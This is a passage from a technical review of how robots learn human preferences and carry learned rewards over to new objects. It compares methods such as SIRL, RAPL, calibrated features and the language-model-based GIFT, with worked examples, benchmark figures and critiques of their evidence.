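| 0.2 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

To learn φ′, the robot shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects a named feature. For distance to the laptop, a person would choose a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug right beside the laptop. For distance to the stove, they would call two states equal if the stove is off in both. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with φ′ in place of the reward, and an answer of "equal" counts as half a vote for each state. A few ordinary preference comparisons then determine the weights θ.

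The three simulated tasks all included the distance to a stove of varying heat:

- In the block task, a heavier block should stay lower over the table and further from a laptop.
- In the cup task, a fuller cup should stay more upright and further from the laptop.
- In the utensil task, a sharper utensil should stay further from a person and point away from them.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared the method with networks trained on the preferences of 1 to 50 simulated people, using the same number of answers for the first stage. When only one feature depended on context, their method's rewards for new preferences were up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 comparisons. This test favoured their method, because all the answers it received were about the feature that varied. The gap was smaller when all three features depended on context.

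The paper also reports that its method needs a tenth as many preference comparisons as its rivals to reach the same accuracy. This saving applies to the second stage, after a person has given 100 to 300 answers in the first. The saving is therefore most useful to someone who will reuse the calibrated features for many rewards, which the method allows without retraining them.

When heat and fullness took continuous values, the learned features failed to capture that distance stops mattering if the stove is off or the cup is empty, even though this case motivates the method. Randomly chosen pairs rarely include such states. The researchers did not see this problem in their user study, where heat and sharpness took only a few values.

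In that study, 12 people taught the robot how utensil sharpness and stove heat should affect its distance from a human and from the stove. They answered 100 queries for each feature and then rated versions trained on 25, 50 or all 100 answers, along with the uncalibrated feature, without knowing which was which. They rated every trained version above the uncalibrated feature. Ratings improved between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off. The participants judged displays of the learned relationship, so the study shows that people can teach these relationships and recognise them afterwards, but it doesn't show that a robot following them behaves well.

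### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

All these methods spend some of the person's time on uninformative questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from demonstrations and look for features that need clarification. In their example, someone carefully keeps a coffee cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup. The model of the demonstrator separates the two possibilities:

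p(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how much attention they gave it while demonstrating. A laptop weight of 5 with no attention produces the same demonstrations as a weight of 0 with full attention, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't help. The algorithm flags features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them, using simulated policies to establish what is normal for each feature. The robot then says, for instance, that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. This recovered rewards significantly better than random queries did. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after simply watching the robot.

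*Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (2025) relies on a person to notice when the robot does something wrong and step in. The robot then learns a feature that explains the failure. In an experiment with 48 participants on household tasks, adding features this way improved performance and the participants' ratings of workload and usability. Stepping in takes less foresight than describing preferences in advance, but the robot has to make the mistake first.

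### Choosing between the methods

The best choice depends on what will change and on what the person can easily judge.

| Method | What the person does | What can change afterwards | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | Picks the two most alike of three trajectories | The preference, or the person | The features that matter |
| RAPL | Ranks three videos | The robot body; irrelevant colours | The preference |
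| Calibrated features | Says where the robot better respects a named feature | Conditions such as heat or fullness; the weights | The list of features |
| Targeted requests (Merker and colleagues) | Gives new demonstrations with a named feature in mind | Little in itself; it fills gaps in the original data | The list of candidate features |

SIRL has the broadest aim but, so far, the weakest evidence from real people. RAPL looks like the best option for learning a single settled preference from camera input, because 20 rankings were enough to change what a real robot did. If people can already name what matters, asking them for hundreds of similarity judgements seems wasteful. Each answer carries more information when they name a feature or, as in the work of Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, give a reason with each comparison. Policies trained with the rewards that group's method learned were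 up to twice as effective on new tasks.

Differences between people complicate the choice. Bobu and colleagues pooled answers from several people and found that the embedding worked for someone new. But in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study, only 6 of the 12 participants shared a general view of how sharpness should affect distance from a person, and the other 6 described five variations on it. For the stove, 7 agreed and the other 5 each had their own version. The two findings are compatible if people agree on which features matter but not on the details. In that case, it makes sense to pool answers about the features and ask each user separately about the details.

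Real people also answer less consistently than simulated ones. In the simulations for *Context Matters*, the simulated person chose correctly 88% of the time when two states' calibrated features differed by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99.8% of the time when they differed by 0.3. Few people could judge a robot's distance from a stove that consistently, so the much smaller gain in SIRL's user study is a better guide to what to expect.

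New objects are the hardest case for all of these methods. Calibrated features can handle an unfamiliar knife if they receive its sharpness as a number, because the learned relationship depends on sharpness and not on which knife it is. But there is no such number for how useful clay is in an art class unless someone included one. RAPL can produce an embedding for a video of clay going into a bag, but rankings of paintbrush videos give no reason to expect that embedding to be close to those of good videos.

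Asking people directly which behaviours are similar would help, but their answers depend on their purpose. If a robot packs a paintbrush in one attempt, clay in another and a toothbrush in a third, a person preparing for art class would pair the paintbrush with the clay. The same person sorting things to rinse in the sink might pair the two brushes. SIRL's loss would pull the embedding in opposite directions for these two answers, because the query doesn't record the person's purpose.

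## Matching new objects to known ones by appearance or by name

A robot can also keep its learned reward and change how it describes the new scene. If the reward only covers paintbrushes and the new scene contains clay, the robot can relabel the clay as a paintbrush and score that description instead. This is state matching, which Amin and colleagues call alignment. It requires no new demonstrations or retraining, but a bad match produces a bad score. The simplest way to match objects is by appearance or name.

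### Scoring a relabelled scene

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the objects in the new scene.
2. Compare each one with the objects in the training scenes. Give it the label of the closest one, or label it a distractor if nothing is close enough.
3. Leave everything else unchanged, including the positions of the objects and the robot arm.
4. Apply the old reward to the relabelled states.

The score for an attempt ξ′ in the new scene is R(f(ξ′)), where f is the relabelling and R is the reward. R keeps its original features and weights, so if a correct label would have prevented an error on a new object, that error comes from f.

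Suppose the old reward is twice the paintbrush's closeness to the bag at the end of an attempt, where closeness runs from 0 (far away or absent) to 1 (in the bag). In one of two attempts, the robot packs the clay and leaves the toothbrush at a closeness of 0.2. In the other, it packs the toothbrush and leaves the clay at 0.2.

| Labels | Score for packing the clay | Score for packing the toothbrush |
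|---|---|---|
| Both are distractors | 0 | 0 |
| Clay is a paintbrush, toothbrush is a distractor | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Toothbrush is a paintbrush, clay is a distractor | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Both are paintbrushes | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the second row gives the ranking the person wants. The last row needs an extra rule because the old reward is defined for a single paintbrush. The rule used here counts only the object nearer the bag.

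A match also transfers everything else the reward associates with the old object. If the reward favours holding the paintbrush by its handle, matching a lump of clay to the paintbrush applies that preference to the clay, which has no handle. The robot can then choose the correct object to pack but try to pick it up the wrong way.

### Measuring looks and names

Amin and colleagues test the two surface measures introduced earlier, DINO for appearance and BERT for descriptions, against their own method, which compares objects by the person's purpose. For the visual measure, they generate three pictures of each object with Stable Diffusion and average their embeddings so that one odd picture matters less.

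The robot also needs a threshold below which a new object counts as a distractor. The researchers try two:

- The **fixed threshold** is the average similarity within the training set. If three training objects have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 to one another, the threshold is 0.6. A training set of nearly identical brushes would give a much higher threshold, and the robot would reject almost anything new.
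- The **oracle threshold** is the one that works best on the test objects. Finding it requires the correct answers, so nobody could use it in a real home. It shows how well each measure could do if someone had tuned the threshold perfectly.

The oracle is an upper limit only for these embeddings. A better embedding could exceed it by ranking the objects differently, which changing the threshold cannot do.

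### Why a threshold may not help

A false positive is an irrelevant object that the robot matches to a training object, such as a toothbrush labelled as a paintbrush. A false negative is a relevant object that the robot labels as a distractor, such as the clay. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of relevant objects the robot accepts, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The score is 1 when there are no errors and 0 when the robot accepts nothing relevant.

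In a hypothetical example, a toothbrush has a similarity of 0.80 to a paintbrush, a set of watercolours 0.75, the clay 0.40 and a pepper grinder 0.20. The person wants the watercolours and the clay.

| Threshold | Objects accepted | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.78 | Toothbrush | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Toothbrush, watercolours | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
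| 0.30 | Toothbrush, watercolours, clay | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | All four | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

No threshold classifies both the toothbrush and the clay correctly, because the toothbrush should be rejected but scores higher than the clay, which should be accepted. A threshold between their scores misclassifies both.

The oracle would choose a threshold of about 0.30, for an F1 of 0.80, but the robot would then treat both the toothbrush and the clay as paintbrushes. If it had to choose which one to pack, their scores would tie.

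F1 also weights false positives and false negatives equally, though one can be much worse than the other. When the task is to keep liquids away from electronics, a robot that labels a camera as a distractor may carry coffee over it. If it mistakes a ceramic plate for a laptop, it takes a slightly longer route. A low threshold makes sense for that task, even if it lowers F1. For packing a small bag, false positives may be more annoying.

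F1 also doesn't measure whether the robot matched the clay to a paintbrush or to a canvas, only whether it accepted the clay. This makes no difference if the reward treats the two alike, but it could matter if the person wants canvases laid flat.

### Objects chosen to mislead

Amin and colleagues assembled three sets of confusing objects to find out where the surface measures fail. The sets were for two of their tasks, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and an object could belong to more than one set.

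| Source of confusion | Example for packing art supplies |
|---|---|
| Similar names | Toothbrush and paintbrush |
| Similar looks | Broomstick and paintbrush |
| More than one sensible grouping | Metal paintbrush, wooden pencil and screwdriver, which could go together as metal items or as art supplies |

Both measures produced false positives because the toothbrush and the broomstick were close to the paintbrush in looks and wording. They also produced false negatives because the clay and a tablet with a stylus were far from it on both measures. With the oracle threshold, a measure sometimes worked on one set of confusing objects but then made many errors on another. The researchers' method had fewer false positives and false negatives on these sets, while a language model that matched objects without being given a purpose had a high false-negative rate.

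Similar mistakes occurred on a real arm that chose among four objects. When the person wanted art supplies packed, visual matching led the robot to pack a dish scrubber and language matching led it to pack a toothbrush. When the person wanted valuables stored, the choices were a paper ring and a clock, although an iPhone was available. The clock suggests that shared words are not the only problem with the language measure, since "clock" and "diamond ring", the training object, have no word in common. (The packing task is the safer example for the similarity scores themselves, because the paper contradicts itself about whether a paper ring or a MacBook scores closer to a diamond ring.)

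The third set is the most serious problem for surface matching in general, because the right match depends on the purpose. The metal paintbrush should be closer to the wooden pencil than to the screwdriver for packing art supplies, but closer to the screwdriver for collecting metal items. A better embedding could avoid confusing a toothbrush with a paintbrush, but no fixed measure of similarity could work for both purposes.

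Combining appearance and name doesn't solve the packing problem either. The toothbrush is closer to the paintbrush than the clay is on both measures, so it is also closer on any weighted average of the two.

These tests show that surface matching can fail, but they probably overstate how often it would fail on an ordinary table, because the researchers picked objects likely to confuse it. Of the four tasks, only the backpack and drawer tasks include these objects in their F1 scores, which may be part of the reason surface matching compares less well on those two.

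### How much better embeddings help

The two baselines are also weaker than they could be. DINO dates from 2021 and BERT from 2018. BERT was trained mainly to fill in missing words, which does not ensure that descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The generated pictures show a typical toothbrush, which may look quite different from the one on the table.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much the choice of embedding matters. Its benchmark has 96 written scenarios in which a person has put some objects away, with two examples for each shelf, drawer or other container. The robot then has to place objects it has not seen. The simplest methods put each new object wherever the most similar known object went, but they differ in how they measure similarity. One uses the shortest path between two words in WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of how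 words relate. The other two compare embeddings, either from a RoBERTa model with extra training on a billion pairs of sentences or from CLIP's text encoder. In the last method, a language model summarises the examples as a rule, such as "light-colored clothes go in the drawer", and applies it.

| Method | All new objects | Scenarios sorted by category | Sorted by attribute | Sorted by function |
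|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest name, WordNet | 67.5% | 69.1% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Closest name, RoBERTa | 77.8% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 71.8% |
| Closest name, CLIP | 83.7% | 84.6% | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| Language-model summary | 91.2% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% |

Switching from RoBERTa to CLIP closed almost half of the gap between name matching and the language model that summarised the examples. CLIP matching also did better than the same language model when it was given the examples but did not summarise them (78.5%). The BERT results in the packing tests are therefore a poor guide to how well name matching can work at its best.

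The benchmark is easier than packing in two respects. Every object belongs in one of the containers, so the robot never has to reject a distractor, and 86 of the 96 scenarios involve sorting by general category, such as clothes and toys, where similar names are a natural guide.

The accuracy figures also don't show how bad some of the errors are. Wu and colleagues asked 40 people to compare CLIP's placements with the summary's. Overall, people preferred the summary's in 46.9% of comparisons and CLIP's in 19.1%, and rated the rest equal. For scenarios sorted by function, the figures were 60.0% and 11.2%. CLIP's accuracy on those scenarios was only 8.4 percentage points below the summary's, close to its overall deficit of 7.5 points, so its individual mistakes there were probably worse. For example, when someone had separated formal from casual clothes, name matching could put dress trousers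 with sweatpants.

More recent results are similar. In *RoboTidy*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of name matching in simulated homes, again with two examples per container. Average accuracy was 80.6% with RoBERTa and 85.6% with CLIP, compared with 94.6% for a vision-language model that worked out the sorting rule from the scene. TidyBot's summaries averaged 85.7%, about the same as CLIP matching, because they did poorly in bedrooms (71.9%) but beat CLIP in living rooms and kitchens. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an object could have several acceptable containers and any of them counted as correct.

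Name matching also requires the robot to know what each object is called. The benchmarks above supply the names, and so do Amin and colleagues' experiments, where even the visual measure starts from pictures generated for a named object. On 222 images from a real robot, Wu and colleagues found that CLIP picked the correct name 70.7% of the time from a list of the objects in that scenario, and 52.3% of the time from a list covering all scenarios. If a robot names 70.7% of objects correctly and then places 83.7% of those correctly, it gets both steps right for about 59% of objects. Some misnamed objects would still end up in the right place, since mistaking one shirt for another may not matter, but the loss from misnaming could easily be larger than the gain from a better text embedding.

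### Matching camera images on a real robot

In *Adapting by Analogy*, Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025) tested visual matching on real camera images with DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. They reused a policy instead of a reward, but the matching problem is much the same. When the scene looks unfamiliar, the robot searches its training images for similar ones in which the arm was in about the same position. It then gives the policy the average embedding of the best matches in place of the current view.

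In the first task, the robot had learned to sweep crumpled paper one way as recycling and M&Ms the other way as organic waste. In the second, it had learned to put pens and markers in a mug, using a different movement for each. The researchers then covered the table with a black cloth or introduced new objects.

DINOv2 matching worked well with the black cloth as a background. On the mug task, the unassisted policy couldn't even grasp the familiar objects against the cloth, while the policy with DINOv2 matching did about as well as one that used an expert's descriptions of the matches. The pen itself hadn't changed, so DINOv2 could still find it in the training images.

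New objects were much harder. On the sweeping task, matching by appearance with DINOv2 succeeded in 37% of attempts with corn chips, a crumpled napkin and thumb tacks. It handled the napkin correctly because a napkin looks like paper, but failed on the other two. Corn chips belong with M&Ms as organic waste, but the two don't look much alike. On the mug task, the new objects were a pencil, a battery and a wooden block, and matching by appearance never succeeded.

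The expert's descriptions worked far better. Given a description such as "match pencils with pens", the robot looked for training images where a pen was in the same place as the pencil. This raised the success rate on new objects by 76 percentage points over the unassisted policy in both tasks. The training data therefore contained the right behaviour, but DINOv2 had failed to find it. However, the method takes expert labour, since the robot asked for help about five times per attempt with the corn chips and three times with the battery.

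Gupta and colleagues also note that the relevant kind of similarity can change during a task. Whether a piece of rubbish is organic doesn't matter while the robot is reaching for it, but does once the robot has to choose where to put it. The sweeping results fit this. The unassisted policy could line up its wiper with the new objects but often swept them the wrong way, so a match based on shape may be good enough for the first part of an attempt but useless for the second.

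### Choosing a measure for the task

The most useful surface measure also varies between tasks. *COLLAGE* (Kumar, Dass and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of similarity to select extra training data for a policy from a large collection of recordings. For opening a book, matching by visual similarity retrieved other recordings of books being opened, while matching by motion retrieved a robot unfolding a cloth. For stirring a bowl, matching by motion retrieved recordings of stirring, while matching by visual similarity retrieved recordings of other actions involving bowls.

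On ten simulated tasks, the average success rates were as follows:

| How the extra data was selected | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No extra data | 34.8% |
| Similar motion | 39.5% |
| Similar instruction | 41.1% |
| Similar 3D shape | 44.8% |
| Similar appearance (DINOv2) | 45.4% |
| All four, equally weighted | 46.9% |
| All four, weighted for each task | 50.5% |

To set the weights, the researchers trained a small policy on each selection and checked how well it predicted the actions in five demonstrations of the new task. Someone reusing a reward could similarly label a few new objects and check which measure classifies them best. However, a wrong match matters more for a reward than for training data. It can make the robot pack the wrong object, whereas a few irrelevant recordings among many useful ones may do little harm.

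The person who labels the objects can also check whether any threshold would work. They pair each wanted object with each unwanted one and count how often the wanted one has the higher similarity. In the earlier example, the watercolours and the clay both score higher than the pepper grinder but lower than the toothbrush, so two of the four pairs are in the right order. If all the pairs are in the right order, some threshold separates the labelled objects perfectly. The test is only informative if the labelled set includes unwanted objects that are easily mistaken for wanted ones, such as the toothbrush. The result also applies to only one purpose, so the person would have to relabel the objects before using the measure to sort things for the sink.

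### When resemblance is enough

Surface matching seems reasonable when the objects are the same and only the background, lighting or colour has changed. It can also work for new objects if the person sorts by general kind, or if similar-looking objects happen to serve the same purpose, as the napkin and the paper did. In both cases, objects that could be wrongly matched must be rare or harmless.

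Matching by appearance also helps a robot work out where to touch an object that the person has already chosen. *AffordGen* (2026) uses DINOv2 to find the points on a new object's 3D model that correspond to marked points on an object from a demonstration. *SemAnCorr* (2026) matches points between quite different objects without extra training, but it has to run an optimisation for each pair. If a person has asked for a particular mug, its resemblance to an old mug is a good guide to where the handle is. Neither method addresses whether the person wanted that mug.

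A similarity measure needs some information about what the person means by "similar". Newer image embeddings can take this as an input. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes embeddings that focus on an aspect of the image named in text. If the aspect is "what the object is used for", clay and a paintbrush might come out close together despite looking nothing alike. However, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collected people's judgements of similarity for named aspects and found that vision-language models do not yet match them well. Someone also has to supply the right aspect, and a person who has only shown the robot how to pack a paintbrush hasn't said whether they chose it because it is for art, is made of metal or has bristles.

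## Matching new objects to known ones by the person's intent

A demonstration gives some evidence of why the person chose an object, because it shows what they packed and what they left on the table. Amin and colleagues designed GIFT (Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards) to use this evidence. A language model infers the likely purpose behind the demonstrations, then matches new objects to old ones according to that purpose, without changing the learned reward.

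### Three calls to a language model

GIFT calls GPT-4o for three jobs:

1. Infer the intent. The model receives trajectories that the person prefers and default ones from the same scenes, for example from a planner that takes the shortest path. Each trajectory is a text listing of feature values at each time step, such as how close a banana is to a scalpel. The model returns three possible motives in order of likelihood, with the features that bear on each. The instructions tell it to name categories of object instead of particular objects.
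2. Name what the relevant objects have in common. The model groups the objects that appear in those features and labels each group with a short yes/no question, such as "is this a fruit?"
3. Match the new objects. The model receives the motives, the questions, and lists of the old and new objects. It assigns each new object to an old one or labels it a distractor. Several new objects can go to the same old one.

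In Amin and colleagues' example, the person packs paintbrushes but not snacks. The possible motives are to pack art supplies, to move objects, and to pack flat items. Given the art supplies motive, the language model matches the clay to the paintbrushes and labels the toothbrush and the scrubber as distractors. The researchers run the matching ten times and keep the most common answer because the model's output varies between runs.

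The same procedure can correct a learned reward that is too narrow. Suppose the reward penalises closeness between a coffee cup and a laptop, and the inferred intent is to keep liquids away from electronics. In a new scene, the model matches a glass of water to the coffee cup and a camera to the laptop, so carrying the water over the camera receives the same penalty as carrying coffee over the laptop. If the robot carries a book instead, the model labels the book a distractor, and there is no penalty because the relabelled scene contains no coffee. This works only if the reward's features identify the carried object. A reward based on whether anything is close to the laptop would still penalise the book.

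### Similarity that depends on the purpose

Amin and colleagues write the similarity between a training state s and a new state s′ as K(s, s′ | ω), a number from 0 to 1, where ω is the intent. The match for a new state is the most similar training state:

f(s′) = the s in the training data with the highest K(s, s′ | ω)

The score for a new attempt ξ′ is R(f(ξ′)), as it was for matching by appearance or name, but f now depends on ω.

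In the experiments, K is either 1 (relevant) or 0 (irrelevant), so the formula often doesn't identify a single match. If the training scenes contain a paintbrush and a canvas, both have a similarity of 1 to the clay under "pack art supplies". The language model chooses between them in the third call.

Amin and colleagues contrast the intent "pack art supplies" with "set aside painting supplies". We can illustrate this with the reward from the previous section, which is twice the paintbrush's closeness to the bag, if we assume that the bag is also where the person sets things aside.

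| Object the robot puts in the bag | Match under "pack art supplies" | Score | Match under "set aside painting supplies" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molding clay | Paintbrush | 2 | Distractor | 0 |
| Sketchbook | Paintbrush | 2 | Distractor | 0 |
| Watercolours | Paintbrush | 2 | Paintbrush | 2 |
| Toothbrush | Distractor | 0 | Distractor | 0 |

The clay counts as a full match or no match, depending on whether the model guesses that the person wants "art supplies" or "painting supplies". The demonstrations may not show which is right. In the paper's opening example, the person packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook, which rules out painting supplies. But the paper's first illustration shows brushes and a canvas, which fit both intents. Contrasting them with snacks doesn't help, since snacks fit neither. To separate the two intents, the person would have to either pack or leave behind an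 art supply that isn't for painting.

The instructions in the first call also affect how general the intent is. The model must give motives that are as specific as possible, which favours "painting supplies", but it must also name categories instead of objects, which favours something broader. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may vary the level of generality unpredictably. A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably match objects more accurately, but it still couldn't tell from brushes and a canvas whether the person would want clay.

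The researchers checked the inferred intents by measuring the cosine similarity between each one and the true intent. On every task, the inferred intent scored higher than a generic one such as "the human prefers to move objects". However, this measure compares wording, which is the kind of surface comparison GIFT is meant to replace. "Pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" would presumably score as very similar, so the check can catch an absurd intent but probably not one that is slightly too narrow.

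### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The main tests used a simulated arm and more than 50 objects, with different objects in training and testing. For each scene, the researchers measured pairwise accuracy on 250 pairs of trajectories and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Task | Intent | Gain over the next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Place a mug | Keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects | 7% |
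| Sweep up around a spill | Sweep paper items away from the spill | 7% |
| Pack a backpack | Pack art supplies (or reading material) | 20% |
| Store things in a drawer | Store valuables (or electronics) | 20% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these gains are percentage points or relative improvements. If the next best method ranked 70% of pairs correctly, a 20% gain would raise that to 90% if measured in percentage points, or 84% if relative. Either would be a large improvement, especially since the other methods included the surface measures with perfectly tuned thresholds.

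The researchers wrote the reward functions that determined the preferences in these tests, and they also decided which objects counted as art supplies or valuables. Most people would sort objects into these categories in much the same way, so a language model's general knowledge is a good guide to them. The results are strong evidence that GIFT can recover ordinary categories, but much weaker evidence that it can recover a real person's preferences. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had people teach a robot directly, the participants disagreed even about how far a sharp utensil should stay from a person.

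The researchers repeated two of the tasks on a real Franka arm, with intents inferred from demonstrations on that arm. For the four-object choices described earlier, they converted the robot's scores to probabilities with the maximum-entropy formula. GIFT favoured the clay when the person wanted art supplies and the iPhone when they wanted valuables. The preference seems to have been moderate, since the chart's scale is marked only up to 0.4 and an even split would be 0.25. A moderate preference is enough if the robot always picks the highest-scoring object. The researchers didn't train a policy in this test, so it doesn't show whether one could learn to exploit the relabelled reward.

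Amin and colleagues also show the robot handling similar scenes under other intents. When the intent was reading material, it packed a notebook and ignored an art supply. When the intent was electronics, it stored a headset and treated a valuable bracelet as a distractor. These are good examples of GIFT's main advantage over a fixed similarity measure, but they are single demonstrations, not measured success rates.

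### How much of the gain comes from the intent

GIFT's advantage over image and text embeddings might come solely from the language model's general knowledge of objects such as paintbrushes and clay, rather than from the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues tested this with a version that skips the first two calls and gives the model only the lists of old and new objects, with an instruction to use common sense. GIFT beat this version, one of the baselines in the main tests, by at least 7% or 20%, depending on the task. The simpler version often labelled relevant objects as distractors. On the real arm, it favoured a salt shaker for the backpack and hand sanitizer for the drawer.

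This is good evidence that general knowledge isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much stating an intent helps by itself, because skipping the first two calls also removes the demonstrations. If the old objects were a paintbrush and some crackers, the model had no information about which one the person wanted, so matching a salt shaker to the crackers would have been reasonable. The instructions may also have hurt performance, because they tell the model to ignore any later mention of motives and then repeatedly ask it to use the motives "provided above".

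A fairer test would give the model the demonstrations and ask for the matches directly, without having it state the intent first. The tidying benchmark in the previous section included such a comparison. The language model placed objects much more accurately when it first summarised the person's examples as a rule than when it saw the same examples without summarising them. This suggests that stating the intent itself helps, at least for sorting.

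*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the value of the demonstrations more directly. GIFT's first call builds on the paper's method, ALGAE, which constructs the features of a reward one at a time. The robot plans the best trajectory under its current reward. A language model compares this trajectory with the person's demonstration, names one feature that would explain the difference and writes code to compute it. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then refits the weights, and the process repeats until the robot's trajectory is close to the demonstration.

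They tested it on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup, with a different preference in each of four scenarios. The scores below are from scenes with the relevant object in a new place, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 is the best.

| How the robot got its reward | Distance to laptop | Height above table | Cup upright | Distance to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
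| Features from the language model, without a comparison of trajectories | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Features and weights from the language model | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Fitted to the full state, without a language model | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random choice of trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The comparison with a demonstration made a big difference for the laptop but none for the distance to the person. Without it, the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features. Demonstrations without a language model did no better than chance overall. The experiment used the true features to decide when ALGAE should stop adding new ones, an advantage a home robot would not have.

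### What the error bound covers

Relabelling could distort the reward, so Amin and colleagues derive a limit on the error. They assume that the learned reward R varies smoothly with the intent-based distance, 1 − K. For some constant L and any two states,

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ L · (1 − K(s, s′ | ω))

Adding this up over the steps t of a new attempt gives

|R(f(ξ′)) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L · Σ (1 − K(f(s′ₜ), s′ₜ | ω))

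The algebra is correct, and the right-hand side is small when the matches are close. But R(ξ′) is the score the old reward would give the new attempt without any matching, which is the unreliable score GIFT is meant to replace.

Suppose every step with the paintbrush in the bag scores 2, and every step with the clay in the bag scores 0 because the training data contained no clay. GIFT matches the clay to the paintbrush with K = 1, so the bound requires the two scores to be equal, but they differ by 2. The smoothness assumption therefore fails in the case GIFT was designed for. If it held, the old reward would already give the clay the same score as the paintbrush, and there would be no need to match them.

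Amin and colleagues note that the assumption suits a continuous similarity better than the all-or-nothing one they used, but a continuous similarity doesn't solve the problem. With K = 0.9, L would have to be at least 20 to permit a difference of 2 in one step. The bound for that step would then be 2, the whole difference between packing a paintbrush and packing nothing.

What a user needs to know is how far the matched score is from the person's true reward, R*. For a single state, this gap has two parts:

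|R(f(s′)) − R*(s′)| ≤ |R(f(s′)) − R*(f(s′))| + |R*(f(s′)) − R*(s′)|

The first part is the learned reward's error on the familiar state, with a paintbrush in the bag. The second is how differently the person values the paintbrush and the clay. For example, suppose the learned reward for the paintbrush is 2.0, its true value is 1.8 and the clay's true value is 1.5. The parts are 0.2 and 0.3, so the matched score is off by at most 0.5. If the person wanted only painting supplies, the clay is worth 0, the second part rises to 1.8, and the limit becomes 2.0. If the language model had inferred "art supplies", it would still give a similarity of 1, and only the person's judgements about the clay could reveal the error.

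### Starting from an instruction

Sometimes the person can state the purpose. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) presents language-guided abstraction (LGA), a method that uses an instruction to decide which objects a robot should attend to. LGA turns the camera image into a list of named objects, GPT-4 picks out the ones that matter for the instruction, and the robot receives a simplified image that shows only those. The robot learns a policy by copying demonstrations, without a reward function. A robot trained on "bring me a tomato" and "bring me an apple" can also follow "bring me a fruit", because the simplified image highlights the target in the same way.

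The simulated tests had 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, with purposes such as "something to drink water out of". Eighteen people specified the relevant features, once by typing them in and once by correcting the language model's list. Correcting the list took significantly less time, and policies trained on the uncorrected list did about as well. The researchers defined the correct answers here too, so the test has the same bias towards common-sense categories as GIFT's.

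LGA also worked on a real four-legged robot with an arm, which fetched fruit and threw away drinks. Most failures occurred because the vision software detected an object but couldn't describe it properly. GIFT could have the same problem, which its experiments didn't test because they supplied the name of every object. If the vision software describes the clay as a grey block, the robot may fail to pack it even if GIFT infers the right intent.

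Clear instructions also make a language model's judgements of relevance more reliable. In their mug-carrying experiments with masks, Hwang and colleagues found that the model marked every number that mattered when the instruction was clear, but missed some when it had to clarify a vague one. GIFT's intent is an ordinary sentence, so a user could read it before the robot starts work and change "painting supplies" to "art supplies". That would take a few seconds and avoid the least certain step of the method.

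### Knowing when to ask

GIFT has no way to report uncertainty. The model is instructed to label an object a distractor if it finds no strong match, which is risky when the task is to protect things, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. Keeping only the most common answer from the ten repeated runs also discards some information about confidence, since a match chosen in 6 runs is less certain than one chosen in all 10. Even full agreement wouldn't guarantee a correct match if every run started from the same wrong intent.

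Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, extend LGA with a rule for asking the person. In their example, someone gives two demonstrations of throwing away a can and moves differently when there are electronics nearby. The instruction doesn't explain the difference, so a language model proposes hidden preferences that might, and gives each a probability pᵢ. The robot then computes the entropy of these probabilities:

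H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If H is above a threshold, the robot asks the person what they prefer. Otherwise it adopts the most likely preference.

GIFT already produces three candidate motives, so the same rule could apply to it. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 give 0.86. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot would ask only in the second case. The question is useful only if the motives lead to different matches for the objects on the table. "Art supplies" and "painting supplies" lead to the same match for watercolours but not for clay. It would probably be better to run the matching once for each motive and ask when the matches differ. None of this helps if the person's real motive isn't among the candidates. When the person finds the preference hard to put into words, it may be more useful to ask for a new demonstration, as in the work of Merker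 and colleagues.

### Correcting the robot afterwards

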